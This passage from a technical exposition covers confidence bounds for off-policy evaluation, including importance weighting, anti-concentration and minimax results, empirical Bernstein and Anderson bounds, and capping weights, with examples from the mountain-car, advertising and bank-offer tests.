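Going from one candidate to a thousand multiplies Cantelli's requirement by about a thousand but adds only $2\ln(1000)$, or about 14 units, to the sub-Gaussian requirement. This is the main practical reason to want a requirement that grows logarithmically. The sub-Gaussian requirement also stays fairly close to the normal one, so a guarantee at the actual sample size need not require much more data than an approximation.

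Suppose a site has 200,000 visits a day and a thousand candidate policies that each take their own rare action, and its operators want every estimate to be less than 0.1 too high. Bernstein's inequality requires about 1.06 million records, or just over five days of visits. Cantelli's requires about a billion, or nearly fourteen years. For a single candidate, the figures are about 320,000 and 950,000 records, a difference of three days.

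A team that judges one policy at a moderate $\delta$ therefore gains little from an exponential bound. Above $\delta\approx0.28$, Cantelli's requirement is the smaller of the two.

These calculations treat $\sigma^2$ as known. In practice, it has to be estimated from the log, and empirical Bernstein bounds are one way to account for the error in that estimate.

### How good is plain importance weighting?

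The variance of a weighted reward depends on the rewards, which the team knows least about. A cruder limit depends only on the weights. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{Var}(WR)\le\mathbb{E}[W^2R^2]\le\mathbb{E}[W^2]=:I_2.$$

The second moment $I_2$ measures how far apart the two policies are. It equals 1 when they coincide, and it is 1,000 for the rare action. With Chebyshev's inequality it gives the polynomial bound for the importance-weighted estimate: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

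$$\lvert\hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}-v\rvert\le\sqrt{\frac{I_2}{\delta n}}.$$

Metelli and colleagues extend this to cases where $I_2$ is infinite but some lower moment $I_\alpha=\mathbb{E}[W^\alpha]$ is finite, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. The error is then at most

$$4\Big(\frac{I_\alpha}{\delta n^{\alpha-1}}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example where the behaviour policy takes the action with probability $x$, $I_\alpha$ is $1/(2-\alpha)$, which is finite for every $\alpha$ below 2. At $\alpha=1.5$ the limit shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many records.

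Perhaps the factor $1/\delta$ only reflects a weak proof, and a cleverer argument would replace it with a logarithm. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that this is impossible if the argument may use only the moments of the weights. Their result is an anti-concentration theorem, meaning that it gives an error which the estimate reaches at least so often. In the simplified form of the 2025 paper, it covers any $\alpha$ above 1 and up to 2, any $\delta$ below $1/e$ (about 0.37), and

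$$n\ge e\,\delta\,\max\big\{1,(I_\alpha-1)^{1/(\alpha-1)}\big\}.$$

Under these conditions there are two policies and a reward between −1 and 1 for which, with probability at least $\delta$,

$$\lvert\hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}-v\rvert\ge\Big(\frac{I_\alpha-1}{e\,\delta\,n^{\alpha-1}}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=2$ the right-hand side is $\sqrt{(I_2-1)/(e\delta n)}$, which depends on $\delta$ and $n$ in the same way as Chebyshev's limit. When the two policies coincide, $I_\alpha=1$ and the theorem is trivial, as expected, because Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sub-Gaussian limit.

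### One heavy record

A problem that attains the polynomial rate is easy to build. Let one action always pay 1 and everything else pay 0. The behaviour policy takes that action with probability $q=\delta/n$ and the target policy takes it with probability $p$, so the target policy's value is $p$. The second moment is

$$I_2=1+\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)},$$

so to hold $I_2$ fixed, $p$ must be about $\sqrt{(I_2-1)q}$.

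The action is missing from most logs, and the estimate is then 0. A fraction of about $\delta$ of the logs contain it once, and the estimate is then

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac pq=\frac p\delta\approx\sqrt{\frac{I_2-1}{\delta n}}.$$

A single record thus makes the estimate $1/\delta$ times the true value.

The table shows this construction for $I_2=10$ and 10,000 records. The sub-Gaussian limit in the last column is $\sqrt{2I_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$.

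| $\delta$ | Weight of the action | True value | Importance-weighted estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Chebyshev's limit on the error | Sub-Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,340 | 0.0067 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.0005 | 13,400 | 0.0007 | 1.34 | 0.57 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.00005 | 42,400 | 0.0002 | 4.24 | 0.81 | 4.47 | 0.14 |

Both estimates in the table are for logs that contain the action once. The importance-weighted estimate's error is close to Chebyshev's limit in every row, so that limit is nearly tight here. In the last row, which uses the failure probability for a thousand candidates, this error is about 30 times the sub-Gaussian limit.

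The theorem's proof uses three outcomes with rewards $-a$, 0 and $a$, where the two extremes are equally rare, so the true value is 0. The probability that exactly one of the $n$ records has an extreme reward, of either sign, is at least $\delta$. Only overestimates matter for a lower bound on value, and by symmetry they account for half of that probability.

The anti-concentration theorem guarantees a large error only with probability at least $\delta$, so it need not describe most logs. The upper limit on the error holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and Metelli and colleagues show the two results side by side with these probabilities in their 2021 conference slides. In the first row of the table, about 95% of logs give an estimate of 0, which is wrong by only 0.0067. The large errors occur in the remaining 5%, which is enough to rule out a tighter guarantee. If the error reaches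 some size with probability $\delta$, no smaller limit can hold with probability above $1-\delta$.

The proof builds a new pair of policies for each $\delta$ and $n$, although the theorem's wording suggests that one pair works for every $\delta$. No single pair with a finite $I_2$ could work for every $\delta$ at a given $n$. The chance of an error above $t$ would have to fall no faster than $1/t^2$, and a tail that heavy makes the variance infinite.

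For a fixed pair of policies with bounded weights, Bernstein's inequality holds, and it contains a logarithm. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bernstein's inequality also contains the largest weight, which the theorem doesn't limit. In the last row of the table, that weight is so large that, despite the logarithm, the version of Bernstein's inequality above gives an error bound of about 28, which is worse than Chebyshev's 4.47.

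The heavy tail also appears in data not designed to produce it. Metelli and colleagues turned the small classification dataset "glass" into logs of 30 records, where the actions are labels and a correct label earns a reward. The behaviour policy followed one classifier about 90% of the time, and the target policy followed another almost always. The error of the importance-weighted estimate exceeded 1, the whole range of the rewards, in 3.3% of 5,000 simulated logs. It exceeded 5 in 2.0% of them and 10 in 0.14%. If the tail had the Gaussian form $e^{-c\varepsilon^2}$ and 2% of errors exceeded 5, fewer than one in a million would exceed 10.

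### Self-normalising does not restore the logarithm

The self-normalised estimate can't reach 4.24, because it stays within the range of the rewards. At small $\delta$ or with few records this is a real advantage, and the error limit that Metelli and colleagues prove for it includes the cap. With rewards between −1 and 1, the error is at most

$$2\min\Big\{1,\;2\Big(\frac{I_\alpha}{\delta n^{\alpha-1}}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big\}$$

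with probability at least $1-\delta$. Below the cap, the dependence on $\delta$ is the same as for plain weighting.

They also prove that this dependence is real. For $\delta$ below $1/e$ and

$$n\ge\max\Big\{\frac{e\,\delta}{I_\alpha-1},\Big(\frac{I_\alpha-1}{\delta}\Big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}\Big\},$$

some problem makes the error of the self-normalised estimate at least half the anti-concentration limit for plain weighting, again with probability at least $\delta$. The condition on $n$ keeps the claimed error within the possible range. With $\alpha=2$, $I_2=10$ and $\delta=0.00005$, it requires 180,000 records. At that size the theorem allows an error of 0.30, about nine times the sub-Gaussian limit of 0.033.

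Kuzborskij and colleagues have a nearly exponential bound for the self-normalised estimate. The two results are compatible because that bound contains quantities that depend on the weights and need not shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ for every pair of policies.

### A limit for every estimator

A different estimator might do better than both. The 2025 paper uses a minimax lower bound to show how much better it could be. No estimator's worst-case error can fall below this bound, which applies to the estimator's error and not to a policy's value.

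The argument compares two worlds with the same two policies. One action always gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and every other action gives 0 in both. The target policy takes this action with probability $p$, so its value is $p$ in the first world and 0 in the second. The behaviour policy takes it with probability $q$, so the action never appears in a log of $n$ actions with probability $(1-q)^n$. Such a log is the same in both worlds, so any estimate computed from it is wrong by at least $p/2$ in one of them.

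Now choose $q$ so that $(1-q)^n=2\delta$. In at least one of the two worlds, the error is then at least $p/2$ with probability at least $\delta$. This choice makes $q$ about $\ln(1/(2\delta))/n$, and for a fixed $I_2$ the probability $p$ is again about $\sqrt{(I_2-1)q}$. The unavoidable error is therefore about

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{(I_2-1)\ln(1/(2\delta))}{n}}.$$

The logarithm comes from the chance that the action never appears in the log. That chance is $2\delta$ when the action's expected number of appearances is about $\ln(1/(2\delta))$.

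Metelli and colleagues state the general result for $\delta<1/4$, $I_\alpha\ge3$ and

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\big(1-2^{1/(1-\alpha)}\big)},$$

where $\alpha$ is above 1 and at most 2. For every estimator, there are policies and a reward between −1 and 1 for which, with probability at least $\delta$,

$$\lvert\hat v_n-v\rvert\ge\frac1{\sqrt6}\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}I_\alpha^{1/\alpha}.$$

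With $\alpha=2$, the condition on $n$ becomes $n\ge\ln(1/\delta)$ and the error becomes $\sqrt{I_2\ln(1/\delta)/(6n)}$, which is the sub-Gaussian rate.

The stated conditions are not quite sufficient. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, an estimator that always returns 0 has error at most 1, so the result can't hold where its right-hand side exceeds 1. For $\alpha=2$, the number of records must also be at least of the order of $I_2\ln(1/\delta)$ to keep $p \le 1$ in the construction. The proof also uses the inequality $\ln(1/(1-q))\ge q$ in the wrong direction at one step. Fixing this may change the constant $1/\sqrt6$ but not the rate.

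For $I_2=10$ and 10,000 records, the two-world argument gives an unavoidable error of about 0.023 at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.046 at $\delta=0.00005$, so making the failure probability a thousand times smaller only doubles the error. Over the same range, the error of the importance-weighted estimate in the table grows more than thirtyfold. Plain and self-normalised weighting both fall short of the minimax rate in their dependence on $\delta$. The dependence on $I_2$ is unavoidable, because no estimator can compensate for a large difference between the two policies.

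This shortfall does not show up in mean squared error. The mean squared error of plain importance weighting is at most $I_2/n$, and Metelli and colleagues show that no estimator can improve on this bound across all problems by more than a constant factor. Plain weighting is therefore already about as good as possible by this measure.

The two kinds of guarantee are not interchangeable. If the error is at most $\sqrt{C\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $\delta$, then the mean squared error is at most

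$$\int_0^1\frac{C\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\,d\delta=\frac Cn.$$

A sub-Gaussian bound therefore implies a good mean squared error, but a good mean squared error implies only Chebyshev's bound. Substituting Chebyshev's bound into the same integral gives $\int_0^1 d\delta/\delta$, which is infinite, so that bound isn't even enough to show that the mean squared error is finite.

The same paper's power-mean estimator attains the minimax rate, up to a constant, when there are enough records. It does this by shrinking large weights towards 1, which biases the estimate.

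## How is a lower bound computed from logged data?

A lower bound is an estimate minus a margin, and a team has to compute the margin from the log and from facts it knows beforehand. The team cannot compute the margin from Bernstein's inequality, as given above, because it depends on the true variance, which is unknown. The margin also depends on the largest possible weighted reward, which the team can often work out but which may be very large.

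Thomas and colleagues named the task high-confidence off-policy evaluation. A method for this task takes a log, a target policy and a failure probability $\delta$, and returns a lower bound on the policy's value. Given a performance level instead of $\delta$, it should also return the confidence that the policy reaches that level.

The logs consist of histories, each with up to $T$ decisions. The return $R_i$ of a history is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its weight $W_i$ is the product of the weights of its decisions, and its weighted return is $X_i=W_iR_i$. Under overlap, the expectation of $X_i$ is the target policy's value $v$, just as it is for a weighted click when each history is a single decision. $X_i$ is never negative, but its largest possible value, $b$, may be huge. For example, if a history has 20 decisions and each has a weight of 3, the history's weight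 is about 3.5 billion.

### Three bounds on an average

Write $\bar X$ for the average of the $n$ weighted returns, which is the importance-weighted estimate. Each inequality below holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$v\ge\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin depends only on $b$, $n$ and $\delta$, so two logs of the same size get the same margin even if the weighted returns are nearly equal in one and vary widely in the other.

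Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the true variance in Bernstein's inequality with the variance in the sample, $\hat\sigma^2$. Their proof combines two statements, each of which may fail with probability $\delta/2$. The first is a version of Bernstein's inequality, which limits the error of the average by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{b\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

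The second limits how far the true standard deviation can exceed the one in the sample:

$$\sigma\le\hat\sigma+b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

By the union bound, both are true with probability at least $1-\delta$. Substituting the second into the first adds at most $2b\ln(2/\delta)/(n-1)$ to the margin, and together with the third of $b$ already there this gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

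$$v\ge\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here $b$ is divided by roughly $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so its effect shrinks much faster as the log grows. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that splitting $\delta$ equally makes the interval only about 11% longer at $\delta=0.05$ in large samples, and proves a sharper version of the bound.

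The last term matters most when the log looks reassuring. In the earlier example with complaints, the sample variance was 0 in most logs of 500 records, so the normal interval had zero width. The same inequality gives upper limits, and its last term in this case is about 17, so the upper limit on the complaint rate is far above 1 and the team has no grounds for deploying.

Anderson's bound, from 1969, uses the whole distribution of the weighted returns. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the fraction of weighted returns in the log that are at most $x$, and $F(x)$ the corresponding probability. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the two differ by no more than

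$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every $x$ at once. The average of a variable that is never negative is the area between its distribution function and 1. The smallest average compatible with the band around $\hat F$ therefore gives

$$v\ge\int_0^\infty\max\{0,\,1-\hat F(x)-\varepsilon\}\,dx.$$

This amounts to setting the largest fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weighted returns to 0 and then averaging. The limit $b$ does not appear. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound does not depend on the value of the largest observed weighted return either, because that return is always among those set to 0. Thomas and colleagues describe the bound as depending on this value instead of $b$, and their formula does start from it, but it cancels out.

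Setting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the values to 0 lowers the average by at most $\varepsilon b$. This equals Hoeffding's margin if both bounds use the same logarithm, so Anderson's bound is then never looser than Hoeffding's. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, also rank them in this order. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) adds that Anderson's two-sided interval can be half as wide as Hoeffding's, when all the samples are equal.

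The three bounds behave differently in the earlier example of the rare action. In a log of 200,000 records with 100 successes, each with weight 1,000, the estimate is 0.5.

| Bound | How the margin depends on $b$ | Lower bound at $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | proportional to $b/\sqrt n$ | −2.24 |
| Empirical Bernstein | one term proportional to $b/n$ | 0.32 |
| Anderson | no direct dependence | 0 |

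Anderson's bound is 0 because successes make up only 0.05% of the records, while $\varepsilon$ is 0.30%. With a band this wide, all the successes could be due to chance, and the bound would stay at 0 until the log reached about 7.4 million records. The band around $\hat F$ has the same width everywhere, but the frequency of a rare event can be estimated much more precisely than this width implies. The standard error of the success frequency here is 0.005%, a sixtieth of $\varepsilon$. Empirical Bernstein benefits from this precision through the sample variance.

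Anderson's bound also requires the weighted returns to come from the same distribution, so Thomas and colleagues could use it only when a single behaviour policy had produced the log. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities require independence but not identical distributions.

### Capping the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that uses the variance, as empirical Bernstein does, but that doesn't depend on $b$. Their Theorem 1 rests on a simple observation. If we replace every weighted return above some level $c$ with $c$ itself, the average can only fall. With $Y_i=\min\{X_i,c\}$,

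$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i]\le\mathbb{E}[X_i]=v,$$

so any lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the target policy's value. The capped values lie between 0 and $c$, and empirical Bernstein applies to them with $c$ in place of $b$. Write $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ for their average and sample variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v\ge\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

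The full theorem allows a different cap for each history, which helps when several behaviour policies produced the log.

A small example shows how much capping the weights can help. On 99% of visits to a site, the behaviour policy chooses evenly between two advertisements, and the target policy always shows the one that visitors click 60% of the time. On the other 1%, the target policy always takes an action that also earns a click 60% of the time, but the behaviour policy takes that action with probability 0.001. The target policy's value is therefore 0.6. Suppose the behaviour policy's value is 0.5. The weights are 0 or 2 on the common visits, but can be 1,000 on the rare ones.

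In a log of 10,000 visits, records with weight 1,000 appear 0.1 times on average, so about 90% of logs contain none. A typical log of this kind has 2,970 weighted rewards equal to 2 and the rest equal to 0, and the estimate is 0.594. These are the bounds at $\delta=0.05$, with a cap of 2 that the team fixed in advance:

| Bound | Result |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −11.6 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −0.29 |
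| Empirical Bernstein after capping at 2 | 0.57 |
| Anderson | 0.57 |

Capping lowers the expected weighted reward from 0.6 to 0.594, but it reduces the last term of the margin from 0.86 to 0.002, so the team can now conclude that the target policy beats the behaviour policy. The cap also makes the result stable, because if one of the rare records did appear with a click, the uncapped estimate would rise to about 0.69, while the capped average would hardly change.

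Capping helps when $b$ is far above most of the weighted returns that make up the policy's value. It does not help for the rare action, because every weighted reward is either 0 or 1,000, so capping at a lower level $c$ multiplies the whole bound by $c/1000$.

The argument also gives only lower bounds. An upper bound on the capped mean is not an upper bound on $v$, because the cap may have removed a large part of $v$. A team worried about complaints should therefore record 1 for a visit without a complaint and 0 for a visit with one, before weighting, and then compute a lower bound on the average of this new reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) recommends reversing the reward before weighting for upper bounds in general.

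The bound remains valid even without overlap. If the behaviour policy never takes some of the target policy's actions, the weighted returns omit what those actions would have earned. Because returns are never negative, $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ then cannot exceed $v$, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on $v$. In the earlier log where phone visitors never saw advertisement B, 0.02 was a bad estimate of 0.26. It is a valid lower bound, but too far below 0.26 to be of much use.

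All these bounds need an average of independent terms, each with an expectation no higher than $v$. The self-normalised estimate does not have this form, because every record affects the denominator they all share. Doubly robust estimates can take this form, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies Hoeffding's inequality to them. But their terms can be negative, and a cap limits only the upper end of their range.

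After capping, any valid bound for variables between 0 and $c$ could replace empirical Bernstein, and there are now tighter ones. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* finds that the intervals in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) are much closer than Maurer and Pontil's to those computed with the true variance. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) proves a bound that is never looser than Anderson's or Hoeffding's.

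### Choosing the cap

A high cap makes the last term of the margin large, and a low cap removes too much of the mean. The best cap depends on the size of the log, because a high cap adds less to the margin when $n$ is larger.

The theorem requires caps that do not depend on the weighted returns they are applied to. If a cap depends on those returns, the capped values are no longer independent, and the proof does not hold. Trying many caps on the log and keeping the one with the highest bound violates this requirement. Each of those bounds can fail, and picking the highest favours the ones that happen to be too high, just as picking the best-looking of 20 policies does.

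Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 1/20 of the histories to choose the cap. For each possible $c$, they compute the average and variance of the capped returns in this part and use them to predict the bound that the remaining 19/20 would give. They choose the $c$ with the highest predicted bound, but never go below 1, since the true value lies between 0 and 1. They then compute the bound from the other 19/20 alone, so an unlucky choice of $c$ can make the bound loose but not invalid.

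Setting aside 1/20 of the data widens the main term of the margin by only about 2.6%. Thomas's dissertation sets aside 1/5, which widens the term by about 12%. The 2015 paper uses 1/20, a fraction chosen after preliminary experiments, and calls its scheme ad hoc. Listing, say, 20 caps in advance and dividing $\delta$ among them would avoid the split, but at $\delta=0.05$ this would widen the main term by about 35%.

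*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* had already combined cut-off weights with empirical Bernstein, though Thomas learned of it only after publishing his own method. According to his dissertation, the earlier method sets every weight above the fifth largest in the log to 0. Because that threshold comes from the same data as the bound, the stated probability is only approximate. Even so, the capped bound was higher than the earlier method's in every experiment in his grid-world simulations, where a program moves between squares to collect rewards.

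### The mountain-car test

The first test in the 2015 paper used the simplified mountain car described earlier, with 20 decisions per history. The target policy was a modified version of a mediocre behaviour policy. These are the 95% lower bounds from the 100,000 simulated histories, whose average weighted return was 0.191:

| Bound | Result |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 (capping, then empirical Bernstein) | 0.154 |
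| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are valid but useless, because the value is already known to be at least 0. Either one implies a largest possible weighted return of about 1.5 billion, which is less than the 2.5 billion the paper states elsewhere, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. With a limit of 1.5 billion, empirical Bernstein would need about 130 billion histories just to bring its last term down to 0.1, and Hoeffding's inequality would need more than $10^{20}$.

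Anderson's bound gives a usable number, but it sets the largest 0.43% of the weighted returns (about 429 histories) to 0. This lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so those histories must have contributed about 70% of the original average. Theorem 1 keeps part of each of these returns by capping them instead. The best cap was around 100, where the last term of the margin is only about 0.009.

Comparing the four bounds is more informative than looking at the gap between 0.154 and 0.191, since all four come from the same histories and have the same guarantee. The gap does not show how tight the bound is, because 0.191 is itself an estimate with a heavy-tailed error.

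Thomas later compared the methods on more pairs of policies, including a harder version of mountain car. Among the bounds with a finite-sample guarantee, capping gave the highest in nearly every case. Anderson's bound was sometimes higher when there were few histories, but both were then too loose to be much use. He notes that a team could compute both at $\delta/2$ and keep the higher one.

### The marketing test

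The second test used the advertising simulator. It represents each visitor by 31 numbers and updates them after every visit, for up to 20 visits. At each visit the policy chooses between two groups of advertisements, and a click earns a reward of 1. If the policy picks each group with equal probability, only about 0.38% of visits produce a click, so most histories contain none.

The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. The team knew these values because it could run each policy in the simulator for a million histories. It then computed 95% lower bounds on the new policy's value:

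| Histories | Policy that produced them | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | old | 0.077 |
| 5 million | old | 0.0803 |
| 6 million | old for 5 million, new for 1 million | 0.081 (printed as 0.81) |

The paper gives the last bound as 0.81, which appears to be a typo for 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the new policy's true value.

The Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Anderson bounds all remained looser than Theorem 1's. Hoeffding's never rose above −22, even with 20 million histories.

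With 2 million histories, the lower bound exceeds the old policy's value by only 0.0005. This comparison treats the old policy's value as known, but on a real site it would also be an estimate. If clicks are roughly independent, its standard error from 2 million histories would be about 0.0002, a large fraction of the margin. A strict comparison would use part of $\delta$ for an upper bound on the old policy's value. With 5 million histories, the margin is 0.0038, so this correction matters much less.

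Thomas's dissertation repeats the test with a simulator based on another company's data, with at most 10 visits per person. It uses 100,000 histories, 90% of them from the existing policy and 10% from one that chose evenly between the two groups of advertisements. The existing policy earned 0.00432 clicks per visit and the new one 0.00496, a 15% improvement. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.00447, so a much smaller log was enough to show an improvement of at least 3.5% at that confidence level. The bound alone doesn't explain why a smaller log was enough, because the dissertation also used a refined method that weights each reward using only the decisions made before it.

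### What a manager learns from the bound

If a manager in the first marketing test had received only unbiased estimates, the estimate would have averaged about 0.086 with either 2 million or 5 million histories. The manager could not have told whether the extra 3 million histories had changed anything.

The bound does show this. With 2 million histories, the data support an improvement of less than 1% over the old policy, which Thomas and colleagues say may not justify the high cost of a deployment. With 5 million, they support an improvement of about 5%. A manager who knows that a launch pays for itself only above 3% should wait in the first case and launch in the second. (Recomputing the bound as records arrive raises the chance of error, a mistake that *Rapid Approximate Aggregation with Distribution-Sensitive Interval Guarantees* (2020) found in an earlier method.)

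A manager may also want to begin with a level of performance $v_0$ and ask how strongly the log supports it. Setting the lower bound equal to $v_0$ gives a quadratic equation in $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}$. Write

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2}{n}},\qquad B=\frac{7c}{3(n-1)}.$$

If $\bar Y$ is above $v_0$, the solution is

$$\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}=\frac{-A+\sqrt{A^2+4B(\bar Y-v_0)}}{2B}.$$

In the example with 10,000 visits and a cap of 2, setting $v_0=0.55$ gives $\delta\approx0.00017$, or a confidence of about 99.98%. If $\delta$ comes out larger than 1, the log provides no guaranteed confidence for that choice of $v_0$.

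Thomas and colleagues plot this confidence against every possible level of performance. The plot shows how well the logged data rule out a loss of a given size and how well they support a gain. However, Thomas warns that the stated confidence does not cover all the points on the curve at once. A manager should therefore decide which level matters before looking at the plot.

### Use on real logs

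Both marketing tests ran in simulators built using real data. The simulators made it possible to check the bounds against the true values, but a real site may behave in ways they do not reproduce.

Adobe used the method beyond these tests. Thomas wrote in September 2015 that its researchers were using the confidence plots to evaluate new policies and working to transfer the technology to the team behind its ad-targeting product. The same researchers also built an algorithm that searches for policies with bounds high enough to justify deploying them.

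Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, report bounds from the real logs of two banks. Each bank's website showed visitors one of several offers:

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 7 | 12 |
| Visits, approximately | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Visits under a random policy, approximately | 20,000 | 250,000 |

The site assigned each new visitor to either the random policy or a targeted one for the whole campaign. The team trained new policies on visits under the targeted policy and computed the bounds from visits under the random policy. The new policies were partly random, showing the offer with the highest predicted value 90% of the time and another offer otherwise.

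This design keeps the weights small. If the random policy at the first bank chose evenly among the seven offers, the weight of a single visit could not exceed 0.9/(1/7), or 6.3. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so few histories had weights multiplied over several decisions. The team could thus limit the largest weighted return when it designed the campaign.

Theocharous and colleagues present the bounds as a way to inform a business manager before a system goes live. But they compared policies on the bank data only through the logs, so their experiments do not show how a policy with a good bound performed after launch. These accounts show that Adobe computed such bounds on real logs, but not that a particular launch depended on one.

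Off-policy evaluation in general still needs evidence of this kind. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses old A/B tests, in which a site showed different versions to randomly chosen visitors, to judge whether a policy that adapts to each visitor is worth deploying. It says more large logs or controlled live experiments would help establish how robust such decisions are in complex production systems.

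## Why accept bias in order to get concentration?

In the mountain-car test, capping the weighted returns lowered their average but gave the only lower bound close to that average. The same trade-off applies more generally. Records with large weights keep the importance-weighted estimate from reaching the minimax rate of $\sqrt{I_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where $I_2=\mathbb{E}[W^2]$. Several estimators reach this rate by limiting the influence of those records, which biases their estimates.

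### Choosing a cap that balances the errors

Take single decisions again, with rewards between 0 and 1, and replace every weight above some level $M$ with $M$:

$$\hat v_M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\{W_i,M\}\,R_i .$$

This is the truncated estimate. Like the average of the capped returns, it can only be too low on average. The second moment limits what the cap removes, since $W\le W^2/M$ whenever $W$ exceeds $M$:

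$$0\le v-\mathbb{E}[\hat v_M]\le\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\mathbf 1\{W>M\}\big]\le\frac{I_2}{M}.$$

The capped terms lie between 0 and $M$, and their variance is at most $I_2$. Adding Bernstein's inequality to the bias shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate falls below $v$ by no more than

$$\frac{I_2}{M}+\sqrt{\frac{2I_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

A high cap makes the last term large and a low cap makes the first term large. With

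$$M=\sqrt{\frac{n\,I_2}{\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

both become multiples of $\sqrt{I_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, and the whole sum is about 2.75 times that quantity. This is the sub-Gaussian rate. Overestimates obey a smaller limit, because the bias works against them.

The cap has a large effect on the earlier problem in which one heavy record ruins the estimate. There $I_2=10$, the log has 10,000 records, and a fraction of about $\delta$ of the logs contain the heavy action once. These are the estimates from such a log:

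| $\delta$ | Weight of the action | Cap $M$ | True value | Importance-weighted estimate | Truncated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,340 | 183 | 0.0067 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 0.0005 | 13,400 | 115 | 0.0007 | 1.34 | 0.011 |
| 0.00005 | 42,400 | 100 | 0.0002 | 4.24 | 0.010 |

The cap depends on $\delta$, so a team has to decide how much risk it accepts before it computes the estimate. A team that wants a thousand bounds to hold at once needs a lower cap for each than a team with one candidate. If a team keeps the same cap while $\delta$ shrinks, the guarantee remains valid, but the last term grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, so no fixed cap gives the sub-Gaussian rate at every $\delta$.

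The cap also has to grow with the number of logged records, because a fixed cap would leave a bias that no amount of data removes. With the formula above, quadrupling the number of records doubles the cap and halves the limit on the bias. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, derive the cap this way, by minimising an upper limit on the error for a given sample size, and prove exponential concentration for the resulting estimator.

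They extend it to outputs with no upper limit, such as the payoff of a stock option, provided that some moment of the output above the second is finite. Heavier tails in the output then require lighter tails in the weights. For the plain importance-weighted estimate, an output with a finite $p$-th moment calls for a finite moment of the weights of order $2p/(p-2)$ or more, so an output with four finite moments needs weights with four. (Their anti-concentration results print $1-\delta$ as the probability of a large error. It should presumably be $\delta$, since Chebyshev's inequality rules out the printed version when $\delta$ is small.)

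### Only overestimates can break a lower bound

A weighted reward is never negative, so the importance-weighted estimate can fall below the true value by at most $v$, but it can exceed it by almost any amount. Chernoff's argument makes the difference precise. For $x\ge0$ we have $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, and applying this to the weighted rewards gives

$$P\big(v-\hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[W^2R^2]}\Big).$$

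Underestimates are therefore sub-Gaussian even without a cap on the weights, and their bound does not depend on the largest weight. No similar inequality holds for overestimates, because $e^{x}$ grows faster than any quadratic.

The heavy tail therefore lies on the side that can make a lower bound false. Shrinking large weights reduces this tail, and the downward bias it introduces can only loosen the bound. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023) build their analysis on this asymmetry in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*. They found that the symmetric intervals used in earlier work on learning policies from logs were needlessly wide.

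The asymmetry depends on the sign of the rewards. If a purchase counts as 1 and a complaint as −1, shrinking the weight of a complaint raises the estimate, so the bias can make the new policy look better than it is.

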